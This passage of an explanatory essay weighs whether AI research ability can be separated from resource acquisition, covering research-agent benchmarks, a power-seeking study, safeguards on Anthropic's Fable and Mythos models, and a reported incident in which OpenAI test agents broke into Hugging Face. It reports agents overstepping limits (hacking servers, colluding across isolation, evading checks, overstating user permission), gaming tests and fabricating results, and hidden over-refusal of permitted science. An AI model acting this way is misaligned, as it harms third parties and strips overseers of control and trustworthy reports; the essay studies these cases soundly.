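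LawZero could limit what users may ask. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that a public version would be safe enough if users could ask only about facts, and not about how agents behave. This would stop them from asking what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. It would also block much of psychology and economics, and the vending question, since a supplier is an agent. Anyone who had the weights could run the Predictor without this rule.

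## Does research itself require acting and acquiring?

Scientist AI would only answer questions, so somebody would still have to buy the materials, run the experiments and convince other scientists. If being good at research includes being good at these tasks, nobody can build a strong AI researcher that is bad at gaining resources. How much of this work a project needs from the AI depends on the kind of science and on how much people are willing to do themselves.

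### The stages of a project

| Stage | Acting outside the model | Budget | Influence over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | None | None | Some, if a funder has to agree |
| Reading | Searching and downloading | Small | None |
| Forming a hypothesis | None | Computing time | None |
| Experimenting | A great deal | Often most of the cost | Some, if it needs volunteers or laboratory staff |
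| Analysing | Running programs | Computing time | None |
| Persuading others | Writing, submitting, answering critics | Small | A great deal |

Nearly all of the acting and influencing in research consists of running experiments and persuading people, and humans can take over both. Spending a budget well is also a different skill from enlarging it. A chemist with $3,000 for reagents has to decide which reactions are worth running, but somebody else may have raised the money. The two skills overlap, though, because anyone who can judge what an experiment is worth can also judge how much to pay for it.

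Mathematical proof requires the least acting and acquiring of any research. The system needs computing time, but if a computer can check the proof, the system doesn't have to persuade anyone that it is correct. Google DeepMind gave AlphaProof the machines it needed, so the system didn't have to acquire them.

Analysing existing data requires no experiments, but it may require access, because owners control who can see medical records and many other datasets. Most of the difficulty in the analysis is judgement. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, which presents a computational biology test, lists skills such as handling ambiguity, revising assumptions, choosing the right analysis and knowing when a result is solid enough to act on. None of these skills gains resources directly, but traders also need all of them to make money.

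Laboratory work requires money and physical action. In GPT-5.4's chemistry project, people and a company's laboratory provided both. A more independent system would have to order its own chemicals and deal with suppliers, which is close to what models do in the vending simulation.

Scientific ability is hardest to separate from the ability to acquire resources in machine-learning research, which is also the kind of science that AI companies most want to automate. Computing power is both a tool for this research and a resource worth acquiring. An agent tests an idea by training models on rented chips, and if the idea works, the same chips will produce a better model next time. The research also requires nearly the same practical skills as self-replication. An agent that can rent machines, move large files of weights and keep a program running overnight can already do much of what RepliBench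 tests, though it would still have to pass identity checks and pay the bills.

### Agents that do whole projects

Early tests of AI research gave agents a fixed task and a score to raise. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate published AI papers. When it came out in 2025, the best agent scored 21.0%, according to Snorkel AI's *PaperBench*, and researchers with 48 hours per paper scored about twice that on some of the papers. By mid-2026, LLM Stats' *PaperBench* listed a score of 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, which is several versions old. Agents have since beaten experts on newer tasks similar to RE-Bench's, such as making a small language model train faster.

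Success on such tasks doesn't show whether agents can do research when nobody gives them a score to raise. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) reports results on scientific tasks that include complete projects, from question to result. GPT-5.5 came within 5.1 points of Claude Opus 4.7 overall at less than half the cost, but it did worse on the complete projects. Doing a whole project therefore seems to take something beyond coding, reading and data analysis, and it also takes money. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on complete projects by 10.2 points, but it took 54% more steps and cost 65% more.

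Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences. AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana, produced three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a leading language-technology conference, although people prepared the manuscript and helped answer the reviewers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewing is also partly random. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

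Kirgis and colleagues gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the model's running costs, separate credit for experiments, and full internet access. The papers' original researchers then graded the agents' work.

The agents handled all the engineering. They fixed crashing machines, used hundreds of hours of chip time and proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own early ones. But the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Each agent dropped its most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, unconvincing tests, and then wrote up negative results. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

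Both agents also managed their resources badly. One spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the other about 40%, although they could check their spending at any time and had been told to use what was left. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its money too quickly. The whole $3,000 was gone in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, with nearly 100 hours left unused. Opus 4.8 had also run its vending machine badly, often leaving it mostly empty. This weakly suggests that research and business both draw on budgeting skill, and that a model can be a good engineer without it.

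| Project | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, chemistry | The laboratory, the choice of proposals to test, corrections to some plans |
| Claude, protein design | Specialised models, a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to run the project |
| Zochi, language research | Preparing the manuscript, internal review, help with replies to reviewers |
| Claude Opus 4.8, machine learning | The question, the money, the accounts, a repair to the scaffold, an extra day, a request for clearer writing |

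None of these systems had to raise its own budget. Their results show that an AI system can contribute to research without being good at raising money, but they can't show that a good AI researcher would have that skill.

The results of Kirgis and colleagues come from two papers and models that are no longer the best. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and the core team says some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, rates the same generation of models more highly, and told Palazzolo that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Both judgements could be right, since an intern usually works on a question someone else has set and gets help when an approach fails.

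In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI classed the models as High in computer security but not in AI self-improvement. This suggests that the models were better at gaining access than at research at the time, though the ratings aren't directly comparable because each field has its own threshold. Ngo expected the reverse, that AI would become strong at science well before it became strong at gaining power.

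### Why tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that a system that only gives answers, which he calls a tool AI, will lose out to one that acts. A map program is a tool AI because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to you.

Part of his argument is economic. If people have to approve every step, they limit how fast the work can go. This is Amdahl's law:

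speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the share of the original time that people take, and k is how many times faster the AI makes the rest. If people take half the original time, the whole process can never become more than twice as fast, however large k is. Gwern's example is automated share trading, where a firm that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't. Waiting for approval matters less in much of science because, for example, cells take days to grow regardless.

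He also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, which matters more for the question of separation. A system learns faster if it can choose what to look at, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run. Suppose a chemist wants to know the temperature at which a catalyst stops working. It is somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, and she wants to find it to within a tenth of a degree. If she tests temperatures at random, she needs roughly 1,000 tests. If she always tests the middle of the range that remains, she needs ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, with ε as the precision she wants, given as a fraction of the range, the two methods need about

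1/ε tests at random, and log₂(1/ε) tests if she chooses each one

Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer, as a tool does, so it can do at least as well everywhere and better wherever action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when action helps. His example of the benefit of acting is AlphaGo, the Go program. It first learned to predict human players' moves, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and reached positions that had never come up in human games.

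Gwern's argument is convincing about the need to make choices, but much less so about the need to acquire resources. Most of the examples are choices inside a program, such as which part of an image a network should concentrate on, and making those choices better doesn't help a system earn money. The chemist's method fits into a few lines of code and doesn't enable a system to negotiate. Playing millions of games didn't teach AlphaGo how to buy computers.

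Acquiring resources becomes relevant when the most informative next step requires more than the budget allows. A system with a fixed budget can choose the best experiment that fits within it. Only a system that can enlarge its budget gets practice at acquiring resources. The danger therefore comes from the options the developer gives the system, and the developer can limit those options, though doing so would hinder the research somewhat.

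### A predictor in a loop

LawZero accepts that research needs some action. Bengio and colleagues propose that a scaffold of ordinary code that people can read should take the actions, while the Predictor only supplies probabilities. The scaffold may use predicted consequences to choose actions, but only by explicit rules, and the guardrail can block any action.

A scaffold like this could choose experiments very simply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains $10,000 if it adopts a new additive and the additive works, and loses $6,000 if it adopts it and the additive fails. The Predictor gives a 60% chance that it works. If the company adopts it at once, it can expect

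0.6 × $10,000 − 0.4 × $6,000 = $3,600

If it first runs a reliable test, it adopts the additive only when the test succeeds, and can expect

0.6 × $10,000 = $6,000

The test is therefore worth up to $2,400. The scaffold can calculate this value for every possible test and run the one worth the most after costs. This gives the Predictor most of the benefit that Gwern describes, although nobody has trained it to pursue a goal.

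The loop also restores the ability to acquire resources, because the same calculation works for loans or rented servers, as it did for the vending owner's offers to a supplier. With this design, however, the goal is written in code that an auditor can read, and the options can come from a fixed list. For example, a loop that may only choose among 200 reactions, with a set budget, can't rent a server.

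A fixed list of actions becomes a problem when something unexpected happens. One agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to find out why four rented machines kept crashing, and it traced the fault to a missing directory. No programmer would have put that repair on a list. To handle such problems, the scaffold has to let a model propose actions in its own words. An auditor who reads the scaffold's code then learns much less about what the system will do, and safety depends more on the guardrail.

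*Tools want to become agents* raises the related difficulty that a planning system asked for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that good planners that don't act on their own would still speed up any later agent, because the agent could use them.

### Do models take more than their tasks need?

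An agent with a laboratory budget and a command line can take more than its work requires. SysAdmin, the test that put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer, measured how often models do this in routine technical work. Azarm and colleagues gave each model ten tasks in a row within one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task, and repeated this ten times in each of four conditions. Some prompts threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and some warned that people would check for shortcuts.

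An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed about 40 of them.

| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | Started later tasks before anyone assigned them |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | Deleted a test script after failing to do the task |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | Returned to failed tasks when its pass rate was too low |
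| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | Finished 42–44% of tasks in every condition |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | Treated a genuine security alert as an attack |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | Built a fake program to satisfy the tests |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | Gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns |

Taking resources was rarer than these totals suggest. Before correction, the judge found it in about 0.9% of tasks on average. The most common kind of power-seeking was changing the computer's set-up without permission, at about 2.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate comes partly from confusion, since it saw the names of later tasks and guessed what they required. Threatening the models with termination didn't raise the average rate, which was 1% with the threat alone and 2% with neither the threat nor the warning in the prompt.

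Power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. A long research project takes thousands of turns, so the average over short tasks may be a poor guide to long projects. The models tested are also old by now. Azarm and colleagues list other limits, including that the judge ignored unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice, and that people checked only a sample of the tasks it labelled harmless.

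Azarm and colleagues counted cheating separately. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini were the most prone to passing the tests without doing the work. OpenAI later acknowledged that GPT-5.6 sometimes did the same. R&D World quotes the company on the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", and reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found so much of this behavior that it couldn't produce a score. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their research projects, and the agents reported their negative results honestly.

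### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they have to exploit a particular flaw in a program. Instead, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research found in six days of work at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They gained control of Hugging Face servers and copied private data, and later also obtained administrator rights over a system inside OpenAI.

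About 95% of the agents ran on one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would read their records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent the following days looking for ways to deceive it, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked.

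METR used AI to sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
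| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, nearly all the agents wanted access because it might improve a score, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. About two thirds also showed interest in computers or passwords that many agents could use. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

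The agents understood that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part in the attack. A few held back. For example, one agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it regarded this as manipulating a real person. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

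This case was extreme, but METR had already documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The attack and the low rates in SysAdmin can both be true, partly because they measure different things. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, the share that joined the attack was at most

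(1,200 / 20,000) × (700 / 1,200) = 6% × 58% = 3.5%

which is within SysAdmin's range, although SysAdmin counts tasks and this counts agents. The average hides how much the situation mattered. Among the 533 agents that had already been in contact with the others for at least four hours, more than 90% took part. A test that puts one agent alone on a computer can't detect behaviour that spreads from agent to agent.

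Large numbers also turn rare events into likely ones. If each agent has a chance p of finding a way in, the chance that at least one of n agents does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an event has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in each of 20,000 independent trials, the chance that it happens at least once is about 86%. In SysAdmin, one model's misstep affected one simulated computer. In July, one agent found working passwords for Hugging Face and shared them, so hundreds of others could build on its discovery without repeating it.

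The agents in July also had more time and more reason to look for a workaround. Some ran for days on a model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, while SysAdmin stopped each task after 25 turns. The safeguards against hacking were also switched off for the July test, so there was little to stop them. Grok 4 Fast did not cheat in SysAdmin, which fits this explanation because it gave up before it had any reason to.

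Scientific questions can be impossible to answer too, and a research agent often can't know this in advance. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also failed to get the intended results, yet the researchers report no break-ins, and the two agents running on Opus 4.8 left most of their money unspent. One likely reason is that a paper can report a negative result, while ExploitGym gave no credit for showing that a task was impossible. The models also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation. A developer could test it by giving the same agents the same impossible problems, with and without credit for a well-supported report that no solution exists.

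## Can a model have both abilities and be allowed to use only one?

OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against hacking before its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Safeguards* are refusals, filters and access rules that stop a model from using an ability it has. AI companies sell models whose weights hold both scientific and hacking abilities, and they rely on safeguards to control which of these each customer may use.

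### Four kinds of control

In *refusal training*, the developer rewards the model for turning down harmful requests. This works when a request is openly harmful, but the model can't verify much of what it reads. If someone asks for a stern letter to a customer who hasn't paid, the model can't check whether the debt exists. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

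A *classifier* here is a separate AI system that reads the requests sent to a model and the model's answers, and blocks those on restricted subjects. Requests about exploiting software or growing viruses contain technical terms that the classifier can learn to recognise. Fraudulent and manipulative messages are written in the same words as honest business, so a classifier for them would be much harder to build.

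*Tool and spending limits* restrict an agent's opportunity to acquire resources. An agent with a $200 prepaid card can't spend $201, whatever it intends. In Anthropic's office shop, people approved every purchase. But agents sometimes get past such limits. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. Very rarely, it started helper agents with the checks turned off. These behaviors appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task.

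*Vetted access* means that the developer checks who a customer is and then loosens some safeguards for them.

| Control | What it restricts best | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Openly harmful requests of any kind | Harmful requests that look like ordinary work |
| Classifiers | Gaining access by hacking | Gaining money or influence |
| Tool and spending limits | Gaining money and computing power | Influence over the people the model talks to |
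| Vetted access | Misuse by strangers | Misuse by approved customers, or misbehaviour by the model |

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone may use it. Organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for security and the life sciences.

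The first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out on 9 June 2026. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in Fable's place and the user got a notice. Anthropic calls this a *fallback* and said that more than 95% of sessions didn't have one. In those sessions, Fable performed as Mythos would have.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed very differently on the guarded subjects. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. When Anthropic tested Fable 5's hacking with the fallback turned off, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress. The two models had identical weights, so the difference came entirely from what each was allowed to do. But nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests.

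A company can also allow one part of a skill and block another. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that Fable could now look for flaws in source code, but still could not write programs that exploit them. Customers outside the security programme can use Mythos to find flaws, but only through Claude Security, a defensive product that scans code and suggests repairs.

The life sciences programme comes closest to separating scientific ability from the ability to acquire resources. Approved biologists get Mythos with looser rules for biology, while all the other safeguards stay on. The model they use is very capable at science but should refuse to break into computers, even though the ability to do so is still in its weights.

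### The cost to science

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of more than 1,000 long professional tasks in 55 fields, built with over 250 experts. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Its safeguards had flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

"Refused" is a little misleading, because the tasks were still answered. The program that ran the test switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 partway through a task and recorded the change only in a separate log. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and Opus 4.8 would have passed 15.8% of those same tasks. The pass rate on the tasks Fable 5 handed over was 17.6%.

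A rough estimate of the cost is

cost = share of tasks handed over × (stronger model's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate)

= 0.35 × (22.8 − 15.8) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

This assumes that Fable's lead over Opus would have been just as large on the science tasks, and that Opus did all the work on them. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. If 35% of the tasks had a pass rate of 17.6% and the rest 22.8%, the overall rate would be 21.0%, but the evaluators reported 22.0%.

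Refusals lower the model's scores far more when there is no fallback model to answer the flagged questions. Vals AI, another tester, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test. With Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions, the score was 93.2%. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.6% and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The same change lowered Vals AI's overall index, which covers mostly economic work, by only 0.2 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback on about 8% of its tasks, mostly scientific questions. An average over all kinds of work therefore understates how much refusals affect scientists.

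Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards several times.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What Fable still hands over |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 comes out | Most requests about biology, chemistry and security |
| August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Virology, toxicology, molecular design |
| September | About 60% fewer security interventions in Claude Code | Writing exploits, penetration testing, life-science research |
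| November | About 60% fewer security blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than in Fable 5.1 | Writing exploits, penetration testing, most biology research |

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the November figures. If the reductions multiply, biology blocks have fallen to 0.15 × 0.6 = 9% of their June level, and security blocks to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. These results are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different sets of products. They also describe everyday use, in which most biology questions come from patients and students, so we can't infer from them how often Fable 5.2 would hand over a task on Agents' Last Exam.

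Safeguards now reduce performance on command-line science by too little to measure. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference well within the test's margin of error.

The safeguards still restrict biologists heavily. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", and the later versions still send most such work to an Opus model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an exercise that suggests how much this matters. Participants had 16 hours for a hard research task. Graders estimated that the results produced with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, and that results produced with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4. By that measure, a biologist without access to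 Mythos loses almost half of the help. These figures are only estimates, however, and none of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Fable 5 had a separate safeguard for machine-learning research. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the model's original system card, which described limits on help with building training systems and designing AI chips, partly because recent models can speed up their own development. At first the model gave less help without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that it soon apologised and made the safeguard visible. Even a rarely triggered safeguard can spoil an experiment if it is hidden, because a researcher who doesn't know that the answers have got worse may blame the idea being tested.

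### What a false alarm means

A high rate of false alarms might seem to show that legitimate research and dangerous work are nearly the same thing. But it depends just as much on how rare dangerous requests are and how cautious the developer wants to be. Suppose that one biology request in 10,000 comes from somebody who wants to make a weapon, and that a classifier flags 99% of those requests and 5% of the innocent ones. The share of flagged requests that are dangerous is

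(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.002

or about one in 500. The other 499 are false alarms, even though this classifier tells the two kinds apart quite well.

Anthropic also chose to be cautious, blocking almost all biology at launch so that it could release the model sooner. It still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as what it calls a safety margin. The August update removed most of the biology fallbacks, and Anthropic found that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. So most of the false alarms in June came from a crude filter, not from a real overlap between harmless questions, such as one about a blood test, and dangerous ones, such as one about growing a virus.

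Some of the overlap between useful and dangerous research is real. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic gives a newer example, the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos 5 predicted how changes to such a virus would affect the assembly of its outer shell, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. An honest researcher and a dishonest one might send the same request, so a better classifier can't solve this. The developer has to know who is asking, which is the purpose of vetted access.

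None of this shows that scientific ability brings skill at gaining resources. Most of the flagged science was in biology and chemistry, where Anthropic worries about weapons, and a model doesn't need virology to earn money or rent servers. In cybersecurity, the overlap does involve a way of gaining resources, but a false alarm shows only that two requests look alike to a classifier, not whether the model uses the same internal mechanisms to answer them.

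### Business, bargaining and persuasion

The classifiers on Fable don't block most ways of gaining money and influence. Anthropic has little reason to restrict these skills, since customers pay for them. It recommends Fable 5.2 for quantitative finance, and with its safeguards on, the model scored 51.4% on a test of business workflows, up from 31.4% for Fable 5.1.

Tests by Mercor, a company that measures how well models do professional work, show that stricter safeguards made Claude Fable 5 worse at diagnosing software faults but barely changed its performance on other professional tasks. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) covers tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, among others. Fable 5 scored 43.6% on these tasks in June and 43.3% in July, when it returned with the stricter safeguards after a short withdrawal. Its score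 on diagnosing faults in running software, which is ordinary engineering, dropped from 69.7% to 50.3%.

Persuasion is similar. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training could run an influence campaign, and the model scored in the range the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test may have become too easy and the targets were simulated people. Fable's refusal training should stop it from helping with an openly dishonest campaign. But writing a misleading advertisement takes much the same skill as writing an honest one, and the model often can't check the facts about the product.

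A developer who wanted a scientific model that earns no money would therefore do better to limit its tools. A model with no bank account, no email and a fixed budget can be an excellent negotiator without gaining resources directly, although it could still influence the people who read its answers.

### Who holds the weights

Classifiers, spending limits and vetting are all outside the weights. They work for Fable because every request runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without these controls. Only refusal training would remain, and further training can weaken it. Developers of open-weight models therefore can't rely on limiting which abilities people are allowed to use.

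A rival can also copy some of a model's skill without stealing the weights, by training a new model on the original model's answers. Anthropic says companies do this on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts, and could release the copies without adequate safeguards. When Anthropic suspects this kind of copying, it sends the requests to Opus 4.8. It has also made the model's reasoning harder to extract.

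The company that holds a model's weights still has access to both abilities. Anthropic, for example, tests versions of its models that have no safeguards. Limiting what customers are permitted to do can stop them from misusing a model, but it doesn't address Bengio's worry that a small group might use its own AI to seize power.

For everyone else, the restriction works only as long as the safeguards hold. Before the June launch, Anthropic offered rewards to anyone who could find a general way round them, and testers found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic wrote that preventing every such method was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and difficult enough to use that it could catch them. To help detect them, it began keeping a record of each request for 30 days.

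Later that month the US government imposed export controls because of a technique that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they returned by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". During the suspension, nobody outside the company could use either model for science, because the dangerous skills were in the same weights as the useful ones and Anthropic could only withdraw them together.
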